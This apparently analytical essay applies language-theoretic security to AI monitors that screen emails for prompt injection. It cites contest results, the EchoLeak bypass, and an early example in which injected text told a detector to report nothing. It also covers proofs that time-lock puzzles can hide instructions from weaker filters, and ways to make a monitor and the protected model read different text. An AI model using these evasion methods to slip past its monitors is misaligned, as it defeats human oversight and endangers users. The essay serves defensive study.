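# Language-theoretic security and AI monitors that read hostile text

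## What an AI monitor does, and what language-theoretic security asks of software that reads input

An AI monitor is a language model that reads text and returns a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Developers use monitors to screen messages before another model acts on them, score answers, review documents and approve the actions of software agents. In many cases, the text may come from someone who wants the verdict to be wrong. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a school of thought in computer security about how programs should handle untrusted input. It holds that valid inputs should form a defined, simple language, and that a program should check each input fully against that language before using it. The founders of LangSec had network protocols and file formats in mind. Applying their ideas to AI monitors is a later inference, though a natural one, because monitors are meant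 to handle input that somebody else controls.

### An email assistant and its monitor

An office worker asks an AI assistant that can read and send email to summarise the two most recent messages. A stranger wrote one of them to make the assistant send something the worker never asked for. To prevent this, a monitor reads incoming messages and holds back any that it flags. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) simulated this arrangement in a public contest. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get past it. Fewer than 1% of the attempts succeeded at every step.

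Four parties take part. The attacker is the stranger, whose only means of influence is the email. The user is the office worker, who made a harmless request and will bear the damage. The assistant is the protected model, which will act on the text if the monitor lets it through. The monitor only gives a verdict, but it has to read the hostile message to judge it, so the attacker's words reach the monitor before they reach the assistant.

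The contest included both main kinds of monitor. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with a written request to report whether the email contains an attack. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function, R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X, C). Here X is the text under evaluation, and C is the context, which consists of the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples. P<sub>θ</sub> is the model with its trained parameters θ, and R is the result, which may be a label, a score, a ranking or a written explanation. A developer who wants the judge to look for something else rewrites C without changing the model.

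Developers train a classifier monitor on labeled examples to output a label or a score for new text. It takes no written request and does not follow instructions. The contest used Prompt Shield, a classifier whose training data Microsoft keeps private. If a classifier outputs a score, the operator picks a threshold and flags every message that scores above it.

An attacker can try to give orders to an LLM judge, but a classifier monitor doesn't follow orders, so the attacker has to evade it by changing the wording or form of a message until the monitor misjudges it. Evasion also works on LLM judges, and it is a practical problem for classifiers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an email that got past the injection classifier in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft fixed the fault before the paper was published and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

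### One sequence for the orders and the text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It produces an answer by predicting the next token, adding that token to the sequence and predicting again. An application has to supply both an instruction and some material to work on, and it has only the one sequence to put them in. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, write the model's response as

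f(s ⊕ x)

where f is the model, s the instruction, x the data, and ⊕ the joining of two strings end to end. For an LLM judge, s asks whether the email contains an attack and x is the email. The attacker cannot change s. But the attacker supplies the email, and can replace ordinary text x with altered text x̃, so that the judge computes f(s ⊕ x̃).

Liu and colleagues define a prompt injection attack as a change to the data that makes the application carry out a task the attacker chose (the "injected task") instead of the intended one (the "target task"). One of their examples is a monitor. A social media company asks a model to label posts as spam or not spam, and a spammer adds text to a post to get the label "not spam". The injected task for a monitor can therefore be as small as printing a particular label.

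An LLM judge reads X and C together, although its formula lists them as separate arguments. Al Masoud and colleagues describe the model as scoring "the concatenated input and context". David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, likewise says that language models in general do not distinguish between data and instructions internally, and only ever predict the next token. Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to give its own instructions priority. In David C's view, such measures add a distinction on top of a technology that does not itself make one.

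The shared sequence explains why injection is possible at all, but how often injection succeeds varies a great deal with the model and its training. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on assistants that ran on models outside it. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 22.8% against GPT-5 with high reasoning. Those figures are for the protected model, not the monitor, and both models are now old.

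Willison (2022) coined the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, to describe examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Willison compared the flaw to SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text separate all the way into the database. But David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent.

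Willison also considered using another AI prompt to detect injections, but recognized that hostile text must not be able to subvert that prompt either. The post reproduces an example by Marco Buono, made within a day of the problem being named, in which the hostile text contained instructions for both the detector and the translation program it was guarding. The detector reported that nothing had happened. This shows that hostile text can subvert a monitor, but one example on a 2022 model doesn't establish how often current monitors fail this way.

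### The LangSec view of input

Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began to formalise the foundations of LangSec in 2009. Patterson had developed a defence against SQL injection along the same lines in 2005. The founding article, *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, appeared in December 2011. In it, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued that a system cannot in practice be made secure unless its valid inputs are simple to parse. Parsing an input means working out its structure, and the parser is the part of a program that does this. A regular workshop has continued the research since 2014. In the call for its twelfth meeting, LangSec (2026) describes any software that processes input as an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the inputs as the programs it runs.

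When a booking form asks for a date, the programmer expects something like "2026-05-21", but a visitor can send ten thousand characters of anything. In much ordinary software, the checks on such input are scattered. One function tests the length, another removes a character that once caused trouble, and a third is written as if the first two were enough. According to the LangSec home page, this habit causes the gap between what programmers assume about their data and what their programs accept.

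LangSec's remedy is to define valid input as a formal language and to put a recogniser where input enters the program. A recogniser accepts exactly the strings of a defined language and rejects all others. For a simple date format, the definition could be four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits. The rest of the program may use the input only after the recogniser has accepted all of it. In a 2026 LangSec workshop paper, J. Peter Brady and Sean Smith state this rule as a requirement to "fully recognize untrusted input before processing it".

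In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus, a co-author of the founding article, explained the reasoning behind the rule. A bridge designer works to a known range of wind speeds, but a parser must withstand any input. Bratus argues that safety in engineering comes from predictability, so the programmer must be able to predict what the parser will do on every possible input, which he says is feasible only for fairly simple parsers.

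Bratus was talking about conventional software. An LLM judge would fail the same standard, because nobody can work out in advance what a large language model will answer to every possible email. That is an inference, not a claim Bratus made.

### Grammars and the Chomsky hierarchy

The theory that LangSec borrows starts from an alphabet, which is a finite set of symbols. A string is a finite row of those symbols, and a language is a set of strings. A grammar is a finite set of rules that generates the strings of a language. Two rules are enough for nested brackets: the starting symbol S may turn into (S), and S may turn into nothing. Applying the first rule twice and then the second gives

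S → (S) → ((S)) → (())

No series of steps leads to "(()", so that string is not in the language.

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky arranged grammars in levels according to what they can express. Each level matches a type of machine that is just strong enough to handle its languages. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, in *Seventy Years of Parsing*, a paper from the 2026 workshop, set out the original four levels and many that later researchers added. The original levels are these, with the simplest first:

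| Level | Small example | Machine that can handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (type 3) | Any number of a's, then any number of b's: "aab" is valid, "aba" is not | Finite-state machine, with a fixed amount of memory |
| Context-free (type 2) | Nested brackets to any depth: "(())" is valid, "(()" is not | Pushdown automaton, which adds a stack |
| Context-sensitive (type 1) | A number of any size, then that many a's: "3aaa" is valid, "2aaa" is not | Linear bounded automaton, whose memory grows in proportion to the input |
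| Recursively enumerable (type 0) | All computer programs that eventually stop | Turing machine, with unlimited memory |

A finite-state machine can't check that nested brackets match, because the nesting can go deeper than any fixed memory can count. A machine with a stack can do it by putting a mark on a pile for every opening bracket and taking one off for every closing bracket. The number followed by a's is a simple case of a length field, in which one part of a message gives the size of another. Network protocols contain many length fields. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, point out that any grammar in which the value of one element affects the structure of another part is at least context-sensitive.

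A language is decidable if some program can take any string and always stop with the correct answer to whether the string is in the language, and undecidable otherwise. The standard example of an undecidable language is the set of programs that eventually stop. One can run a program and answer "yes" once it stops, but if it is still running after a year, there is no general method for telling whether it will ever stop.

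All languages in the three simpler levels are decidable. Lucas and colleagues note that the top level, type 0, contains every decidable language and some undecidable ones, whereas the founding article treated it as simply undecidable. They also use "recogniser" for a machine that may run forever on an invalid string, and "decider" for one that always halts. The recogniser that LangSec calls for where input enters a program is a decider in their terms.

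Lucas and colleagues point out that most real formats have size limits, so they contain a finite number of valid strings, and a lookup table could in theory decide them. Such a table would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe, so a language can be decidable in theory but impossible in practice to check this way. This matters for any argument that applies undecidability to AI monitors, because a language model's input also has a size limit.

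In their 2011 technical report, Sassaman and colleagues derive from the hierarchy the rule that programmers should use a parser strong enough for the input language, but no stronger. A weaker parser cannot check the input correctly. LangSec researchers attribute much cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets hostile code into a web page, to developers who check HTML with regular expressions, which handle only regular languages. A parser stronger than the language requires gives an attacker extra computing power to use. In the founding article, Sassaman and colleagues treat computational power as a privilege that should be granted as sparingly as access to a file. They also ask that components interpret the messages they exchange in the same way, because differences in interpretation, called parser differentials, are a source of vulnerabilities.

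### Weird machines

Suppose a program reserves space for a 16-character name but does not check the length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, where the program may keep a record of what to do next. An attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can control the next step, and can chain such steps together to run a program of their own. That program runs on an unintended computer made from whatever the target offers, including bugs and ordinary features that the attacker repurposes. Sassaman and colleagues call this computer a "weird machine" and regard the crafted input as its program.

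This is why LangSec puts so much emphasis on input-handling code. Crafted input has to pass through that code, which either contains the bugs an attacker can use or lets the input reach bugs further inside. LangSec's founders said that a correct parser greatly reduces the part of the system an attacker can reach, but they did not promise that it makes the system unexploitable.

Applying the idea to an LLM judge is again an inference. If it holds, the attacker needs no memory error, because the judge normally follows instructions in ordinary prose and the attacker can use that feature. The analogy is limited because a language model is hard to program reliably, since an instruction that works in one message may fail in a slightly different one. The attacker also has little to gain from a judge that can only return a verdict, beyond a false "safe".

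In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, Von Hippel and Miyazono argue that securing modern AI systems' structured outputs (answers held to a fixed form) and their use of software tools is inherently a LangSec problem. The programme of the 2026 LangSec workshop included a panel on what special connections there might be between LangSec, AI and weird machines, so researchers in the field still treat the question as open.

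### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A correct recogniser for a defined language accepts only valid strings and accepts all of them, properties that Sassaman and colleagues call soundness and completeness in their technical report. An AI monitor usually has no exact definition of a hostile email, and it misses some hostile emails and flags some harmless ones.

A monitor reads ten emails, five of them attacks and five harmless, and flags three of the attacks and one of the harmless messages. Its false-negative rate is 40%, because it passed two of the five attacks as safe, and its false-positive rate is 20%, because it flagged one of the five harmless messages. Neither rate means much without the other, since a monitor that flagged all ten emails would have a false-negative rate of zero and be useless. Even a false-positive rate of 5% would mean 50 wrongly flagged emails a day at an office that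 receives 1,000 harmless ones.

Abdelnabi and colleagues kept their classifiers below that 5% figure on test data during the contest. They later reran the monitors on 25,323 emails from the first phase that had induced the assistant to use its email-sending tool. At the settings they chose, no monitor flagged any of the harmless test emails. The original text classifier missed 39.6% of the attacks, an updated version missed 32.2%, and the LLM judge missed 0.6%. On 3,688 attacks from the second phase, when participants faced stronger defences, the two classifiers missed 57.5% and 51.3%, and the judge missed 3.5%. The harmless emails in this comparison were synthetic, and a real inbox is likely to be a harder test.

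The monitor that follows instructions did far better than the one that does not, although the shared token sequence might lead one to expect the opposite. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the classifiers struggled because real emails usually contain instructions, and a text classifier may not be able to tell a colleague's request from an attack with the same surface features. A judge that can work out who should do what has more information for telling them apart.

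Determined attackers could still get past the LLM judge. On the contest level where the attacker also had to extract a confidential figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 32% of the teams that tried to beat the LLM judge eventually got an attack through, against 60% for the text classifier. These totals do not separate emails that gave the judge an order from emails that merely looked harmless to it, a difference that matters to anyone building or choosing a monitor. An LLM judge's ability to interpret instructions helps it spot attacks, but also makes it vulnerable to injected instructions. This raises the question of whether a program that follows instructions can safely recognise hostile ones.

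## Deciding whether the forbidden text can be defined and recognised

Before building a recogniser, someone has to define the inputs it should accept. For the email monitor, that means stating exactly which emails are hostile, then finding a program that can tell them from the rest without using too many resources. LangSec's founders thought that many systems fail at this stage, before anyone writes checking code.

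### The minimal-power principle

Sassaman and colleagues regard a parser with more power than its language needs as broken. The first design principle in LangSec's founding article extends this rule to the input language, which should be only as complex as its job requires. If a program has no use for records inside other records, its input format should not allow them.

*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, describes what happened when developers gave users more power than they needed. The search engine Elasticsearch let users write query scripts in Groovy, a general-purpose programming language. Its developers tried to remove anything dangerous from the scripts but overlooked one feature of the language, which let outsiders run their own code on the server. Momot and colleagues think a small language designed only for queries would almost certainly have prevented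 this. They also reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and estimated that developers who followed LangSec's rules would have avoided 35 of them. The estimate comes from LangSec's own proponents, but it suggests that the rules deal with common faults in conventional software.

If the input language is undecidable, no general method can establish that an input is valid. Sassaman and colleagues conclude more cautiously that, in practice, testing is unlikely to uncover anything close to all the exploitable mistakes. In their technical report, they add that "good enough" solutions to undecidable problems end in frustration, with bugs that no amount of testing removes and detection tools that grow complicated without ever being quite right. They present this as a lesson from experience, not a theorem. The lesson matters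 for AI monitors because they are "good enough" solutions by design.

### How a small sublanguage stops SQL injection

SQL injection is the founding article's clearest example of a problem that developers could have solved but attacked the wrong way. It can occur when a website inserts whatever a visitor types into a query written in SQL, the language of database queries. Developers have often tried to prevent it with regular expressions that ban suspicious patterns, but regular expressions cannot follow SQL's nested structure. The bans also block harmless input. For example, the apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text in SQL, so a library website that bans it stops visitors from searching for books by O'Brien.

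Looking for malformed queries does not help either. Sassaman and colleagues point out that an injected query is usually valid as far as the database is concerned, and is wrong only for the application that sends it. Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson therefore proposed in 2005 that developers define the small part of SQL that their application uses and generate a parser for that part alone. For the library, these rules might be enough:

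```
query     → SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'name'
name      → character | character name
character → letter | space | ''
```

The vertical bar means "or", and the two apostrophes at the end are how SQL writes a single apostrophe inside text. The parser accepts a search for O'Brien written this way and rejects every other kind of query, including harmless ones the library doesn't need, so nobody has to describe an attack. According to Sassaman and colleagues, this approach gives complete security from SQL injection, although it doesn't stop a permitted query from revealing something it shouldn't.

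The founding article also argues that validating all of SQL became hopeless once a new feature made the language Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation. This argument conflates checking whether a query is well formed with predicting what it will do when it runs. Checking the form is still easy, and the technical report itself notes that three popular databases use context-free grammars, which are a simple kind. No program can decide in general what a query in a Turing-complete language will do. Momot and colleagues treat the two problems as related but distinct. Software can also parse an email's format easily, and the difficulty lies in what the text may cause.

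### A grammar for a date and a grammar for an email

A complete grammar for a date field takes six lines:

```
date    → year - month - day
year    → digit digit digit digit
month   → 0 nonzero | 10 | 11 | 12
day     → 0 nonzero | 1 digit | 2 digit | 30 | 31
digit   → 0 | nonzero
nonzero → 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9
```

These rules generate 10,000 × 12 × 31 = 3,720,000 strings. The modern calendar has only 3,652,425 days in the years 0000 to 9999, so 67,575 of the strings, such as "2026-02-31", are not real dates. A programmer can exclude them by adding rules for short months and leap years, and a finite-state machine can still do the checking. Anyone with a calendar can find the error in the original rules, count the bad strings and agree on the correction.

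A monitor for an email assistant might instead have to accept "an email containing no instruction aimed at its reader". A first attempt could allow statements and greetings but no commands:

```
email    → sentence | sentence email
sentence → statement | greeting
```

The grammar accepts "The meeting is on Tuesday" and rejects "Send me the minutes", as intended. But people often make requests without commands. Most colleagues would understand both the question "Could you send me the minutes?" and the statement "I still don't have the minutes" as requests. The grammar already excludes questions, but it can't exclude the statement without also excluding "I still don't have a parking permit", which the writer may have mentioned only in passing.

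Quotation causes the opposite mistake, a false alarm. An IT department that warns staff about a fraud may quote the fraudulent message, including a command it wants nobody to follow. If the developer exempts text in quotation marks, attackers can put their own commands in quotation marks. Indirect speech is also hard to classify, because the same sentence, such as "Priya asked whether you could forward the agenda", may pass on a request that still stands or explain why Priya was annoyed last week.

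The phrase "aimed at its reader" raises a deeper problem, because the email has two readers, the office worker and the assistant. "Please book the room for Thursday" is an ordinary request to the worker. If the worker has asked the assistant only for a summary, the assistant should not book anything. If the worker has told it to do whatever Priya needs for Thursday, and Priya wrote the email, it should book the room. Liu and colleagues' definition of prompt injection also depends on the intended task. But a formal language is a set of strings, so a given string is either in it or not, whoever reads it and whatever the task.

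A developer could improve the definition by judging each email together with its sender, its reader and the user's request, which is a practical reason to show an LLM judge what the user asked for. But somebody would still have to write down which combinations are acceptable, and no such set of rules exists for general office correspondence. Banning every email that contains a request would avoid the problem, but the monitor would then block much of the mail that an office depends on.

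### Defining hostile text by its effect

The developer might define a hostile email by its effect rather than its wording, as one that makes the assistant take an action the user's request did not call for. This definition can be exact if the list of permitted actions is fixed. But the monitor then has to predict what another program will do, and an old result shows that such predictions have limits.

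Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. For any calculation that deletes nothing, we could write a program that runs the calculation and then deletes a file. Checking that program would tell us whether the calculation ever finishes. No program can decide that for all calculations, so the checker cannot exist.

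*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters on language models. It distinguishes syntactic rules, such as a ban on listed words, from semantic rules, which concern what a text means or does. Models can read and write programs, and the theorem makes it undecidable whether a program's behaviour breaks a semantic rule. The paper is mainly about users who try to get forbidden material out of a model. Extending its argument to a stranger's email is an inference, and it works best where the email contains code or a procedure that the assistant will carry out.

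They also acknowledge that real models have bounded inputs and real computers have limited memory, so the theorem "does not technically apply". For texts of bounded length they prove a different result, which covers only a model's outputs. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes, such as a cipher, and that a forbidden text stays forbidden in disguise if the recipient knows how to reverse the disguise. For any permitted output *a* and any forbidden output *b*, some reversible transformation turns *b* into *a*, such as one that swaps the two. The output *a* might therefore be *b* in disguise, and a filter without access to the recipient's knowledge has to forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every permitted output, so the filter must forbid everything or nothing.

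This proof depends heavily on the word "might". A filter under these rules would have to block "Good morning", because two people could have agreed to use it as a code. A filter that only has to be right most of the time can let it through. The result also fits prompt injection poorly, because the assistant receiving the email normally shares no code with the stranger who sent it. The stranger would usually have to explain the code in the email, where the monitor can read the explanation.

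### Hiding an instruction behind a long calculation

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a filter has enough computing time to find a hidden instruction. In their main setting, a fast filter screens prompts sent to a slower, more powerful, untrusted model, and must let innocent prompts through. They prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a matching source of adversarial prompts that defeat every filter that runs significantly faster than the model. The adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful output, and the filter cannot reliably tell them from innocent ones.

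The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced this type of puzzle in 1996. The creator chooses two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with a starting number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

A solver reaches it by squaring r, taking the remainder after dividing by n, and repeating both steps on each new remainder, for a total of t squarings.

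If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77, and the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator, who knows p and q, can skip most of this work by calculating (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and finding 2⁴ = 16. With numbers this small, a solver would soon notice that the results repeat. With very large primes and a billion squarings, the creator's calculation is still short, but a solver who doesn't know the primes is believed to need about a billion steps, one after another. Extra processors would not speed up the solver much.

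The solution to the puzzle unlocks an encrypted instruction. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look almost exactly like random bits. A language model that writes prompts uses random bits to choose among possible next words, so the adversary can supply these bits instead. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The receiving model, which Ball and colleagues construct for the proof, recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that doesn't have time to do the squarings needed to solve the puzzle can't detect the instruction.

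Ball and colleagues accept that this model is contrived. Their theorem proves that such models exist, but does not imply that a commercial email assistant behaves like one. They defend the result by pointing out that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real losses, including the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

The theorem also assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this the natural case, because a filter as capable as the model could replace it, and someone would then have to ensure that the filter was trustworthy. That reasoning is less persuasive for an email assistant, whose developer usually worries about the stranger rather than the model. The developer could use the same model as both monitor and assistant, which would remove most of the difference in computing power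 at roughly double the computation, though the monitor would still have to read hostile text. The theorem is a useful warning to developers who put a small, low-compute monitor in front of an assistant that can reason at length or run code, because the assistant may work out something from an email that the monitor could not.

In two other versions of the theorem, the attacker can defeat much stronger filters, including any whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. But the model has to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key that the attacker uses. Another result covers filters on outputs and holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For this result, Ball and colleagues construct both the model and the standard of harm, which neither the model nor the filter can consult. The result proves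 that harm can sometimes be impossible to detect from a text, but not that this is common.

### Whether the cryptographic assumption still stands

Ball and colleagues informally state their main theorem assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. Their formal proof relies on the more specific assumption that nobody can greatly speed up repeated squaring modulo an RSA number (a product of two large secret primes) without knowing the primes. Anyone who can factor the number can take the puzzle creator's shortcut, so a fast factoring method or a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break this assumption.

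This was worth checking at the end of 2026 because AI companies had made discoveries in cryptography. In late November, rumours spread that an AI model had broken RSA encryption. Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the rumours were false. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use. The agencies did not name the affected systems, but the National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on which algorithms to look for and replace. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from that advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a different family of cryptography from RSA, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The NSA did not single out RSA and accepts it with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap.

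Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the warning referred to their findings, as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics but named no algorithm. The assumption appears to stand as of early December 2026, since none of these announcements reports a break in RSA or in repeated squaring. The evidence is indirect, though, because the companies have not published the discoveries and Valsorda was inferring what was not stated outright. Repeated squaring could also have a shortcut that doesn't involve factoring.

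Cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles, which may resist quantum computers, from a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic published new results on lattices on 30 November. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the company's assessment that it had become less confident in the long-term security of lattices with extra algebraic structure and more confident in those without it. Lattice puzzles cannot readily replace repeated squaring in this proof, because the proof needs puzzles that look random. Ball and colleagues leave open whether it can work with other kinds.

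Someone can choose an email monitor without knowing whether repeated squaring has a shortcut. Finding one would invalidate the proof of the main theorem, but there would still be no agreed definition of a hostile email.

### Emails have a maximum length

Because a language model's input has a size limit, a finite-state machine could in theory recognise every hostile email, if somebody specified exactly which emails are hostile. The effect-based definition is also decidable if the assistant's output and its tools' running time are limited, because the assistant then always stops and a developer can run it on an email to see what it does. The halting problem therefore does not prove that AI monitors cannot work.

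But a limit on length doesn't define the forbidden text. Quotations, indirect requests and differences between readers are as much of a problem in a short email as in one of unlimited length.

It also leaves too many inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 tokens. A machine that had tested a million of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁴, so nobody can establish by exhaustive testing that a monitor handles all of them correctly.

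Running one email through an isolated copy of the assistant is practical, and Glukhov and colleagues write that running the model is the only way to determine the outcome of an input containing programmatic instructions. But the trial shows only what the assistant did in that run. The assistant may choose different words next time, or respond differently when the user makes another request or the inbox contains another message.

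Even when a limit guarantees that a program will stop, its behaviour can be very hard to predict. Ethereum is an example from conventional software. Its contracts are programs in a Turing-complete language, and the network charges for each operation, so no contract can run forever. Attackers still stole funds in 2016 by making contracts behave in ways nobody had anticipated. Momot and colleagues blame the unlimited complexity of what contracts could express, which the charge did not reduce.

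LangSec's argument applies less strongly to AI monitors than to undecidable input languages. Recognising hostile emails is possible in principle, but nobody has specified the task completely, and nobody can check a proposed solution on every input.

### What a monitor without a guarantee is good for

Spam filters have the same weaknesses. Spam has no complete definition, and no filter is proven to catch all of it, yet few people would want an inbox without a filter. Detecting malicious software is similar, and Glukhov and colleagues cite it as a field where people who write hostile programs try to avoid detection. These examples count against the bleakest reading of what Sassaman and colleagues wrote about "good enough" solutions, because spam filtering is worth doing even though it involves the endless repairs they describe.

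How far the comparison extends to an email monitor depends on what happens after a mistake. A reader loses a few seconds to a spam message that gets through, but a hostile email might lead an assistant to send a confidential file to a stranger, and the user cannot take the file back.

Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose that each attempt has a 3.5% chance of getting past the monitor, which was the LLM judge's miss rate on the email contest's second-phase attacks. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

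1 − 0.965²⁰ ≈ 51%

after 20 attempts, and about 97% after 100. Real attempts are not independent. Someone who repeats a trick that the monitor recognises will do worse than this, and someone who learns from each failure may do better. The assistant may also ignore an email that the monitor has passed. Still, a low false-negative rate gives much less protection against a persistent attacker than it seems to.

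An operator can reasonably rely on such a monitor when the average result is what matters. If an office receives 1,000 hostile emails a year and the monitor misses 3.5% of them, about 35 reach the assistant. That is a large improvement if each causes only a minor nuisance. Security staff can also learn from the flagged messages what attackers are trying. These benefits last only while the measured miss rate is close to the rate on the emails that actually arrive, so the operator has to keep measuring it.

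The monitor's approval of one email is much weaker evidence, and should not be the only safeguard before an irreversible action. A fixed rule, such as requiring the user's confirmation before any file leaves the company, doesn't depend on recognising a hostile email. Requiring a model to answer in a fixed format also restores a small language that a program can check completely.

Developers can sometimes do the same with the input, as Hansen and Patterson did with SQL. An assistant that only adds meetings to a calendar could accept a date, a time and a room number from a form, and never read the rest of the message. Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the provider approves every possible input and output in advance and the model works like a large lookup table. They acknowledge that this would make the model much less useful, and that checking all the combinations could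 take an unreasonable amount of resources. An assistant that must summarise whatever strangers write cannot work this way, because its users want it to read text that nobody has approved.

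## Checking that the monitor and the protected model read the same text

A monitor can correctly judge the text it receives and still fail to protect the assistant if the assistant reads different text. Many emails contain a plain-text version and a formatted version of the same message, and a sender can put harmless text in the first and hostile text in the second. If the application passes the plain version to the monitor and the formatted version to the assistant, the monitor will correctly label the plain version safe, and the hostile text will reach the assistant unchecked.

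### LangSec's second principle

Engineers build large systems by joining components that different people wrote, and the components exchange messages as strings of bytes. The second design principle in LangSec's founding article is that such a system is secure only if its components perform equivalent computations on those messages. In their technical report, Sassaman and colleagues write E(M) for the encoded form of a message M, and D for the receiver's way of decoding it. An attacker looks for a case in which

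D(E(M)) ≠ M

A monitor adds a second receiver for each input x. Let D₁(x) be what the monitor reads in x, and let D₂(x) be what the protected model reads. A parser differential is any x for which D₁(x) ≠ D₂(x).

Ideally, a developer would prove that the monitor and the protected model read every input the same way. Algorithms can decide whether two grammars generate the same language if the languages are regular, or if they are deterministic context-free languages, which a machine with a stack can read without having to choose between possible next steps. For context-free grammars in general, and for more powerful grammars, no program can always decide this. A program can test two context-free grammars on every string, shortest first, and stop when one grammar allows a string that the other forbids, but if the grammars agree, the search never ends.

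This result is about arbitrary pairs of grammars. Two copies of one program agree, and it may be possible to prove that another particular pair does too. But agreement on which strings are valid is not enough for security, because two parsers can accept the same strings and still give them different structures. For language models, the limit on input length removes the formal obstacle, but there are still far too many inputs to compare.

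Sassaman and colleagues also criticise the advice in Jon Postel's specification of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, to "be liberal in what you accept from others". The advice helps programs work together, but a program that repairs a malformed message has to guess what the sender meant, and two programs may guess differently. Language models accept input very liberally, since they can make sense of misspellings, mixed languages and broken formatting. If the criticism extends to them, which is an inference, two models are likely to interpret some of the text they accept differently.

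### Certificates that named more than one website

When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed file stating which web address it covers. Companies called certificate authorities sign these files after checking that the applicant controls the address. Most certificates follow a standard called X.509, whose underlying notation needs a context-sensitive parser. The notation's specification made it hard to generate parsers automatically, so programmers wrote them by hand.

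In 2009, Dan Kaminsky, Meredith Patterson and Len Sassaman compared how these parsers handled unusual certificates. One certificate listed the attacker's own site, then several banks, then a wildcard. Sassaman and colleagues report that the OpenSSL library returned only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for the banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site.

Another fault involved the null character, which some programs treat as the end of a string and others as an ordinary character. An attacker could request a certificate for a name made up of a payment company's address, a null character and the attacker's address. The certificate authority read the whole name, saw that it ended in an address the attacker controlled, and signed the certificate. A vulnerable browser stopped reading at the null character and accepted the certificate as proof that it had reached the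 payment company. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike found the same fault independently.

The certificate authority checked the name and the browser acted on the result, much as a monitor checks an email before an assistant acts on it. According to Sassaman and colleagues, the authority read the name correctly. A more careful check would not have helped unless the authority also knew how browsers would read it.

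### Intrusion detectors that assembled the wrong message

The closest precedent for an AI monitor is the network intrusion detector, a program that examines copies of a network's traffic and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Computers send data in numbered packets, which may arrive out of order, so the receiving machine and the detector must each put them back together. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed that an attacker could make the two assemble different messages.

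Suppose a detector searches for the word "attack", and the sender puts each letter in its own packet. The sender adds a packet containing an X that the detector accepts but the receiving machine discards. The detector assembles "attXack" and raises no alarm, while the machine assembles "attack". Ptacek and Newsham call this insertion. The detector can also discard a packet that the machine accepts, and so assemble "attck". They use the word "evasion" only for this second case, although it usually has a broader meaning.

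Some of these differences came from mistakes, such as failing to verify a packet's checksum. Others depended on information unavailable to the detector. When two fragments of a packet overlapped and disagreed, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that had arrived first, while Linux and several other systems sometimes replaced it with the newer data. Without information about the receiving machine's operating system, a detector could not determine what message that machine had assembled.

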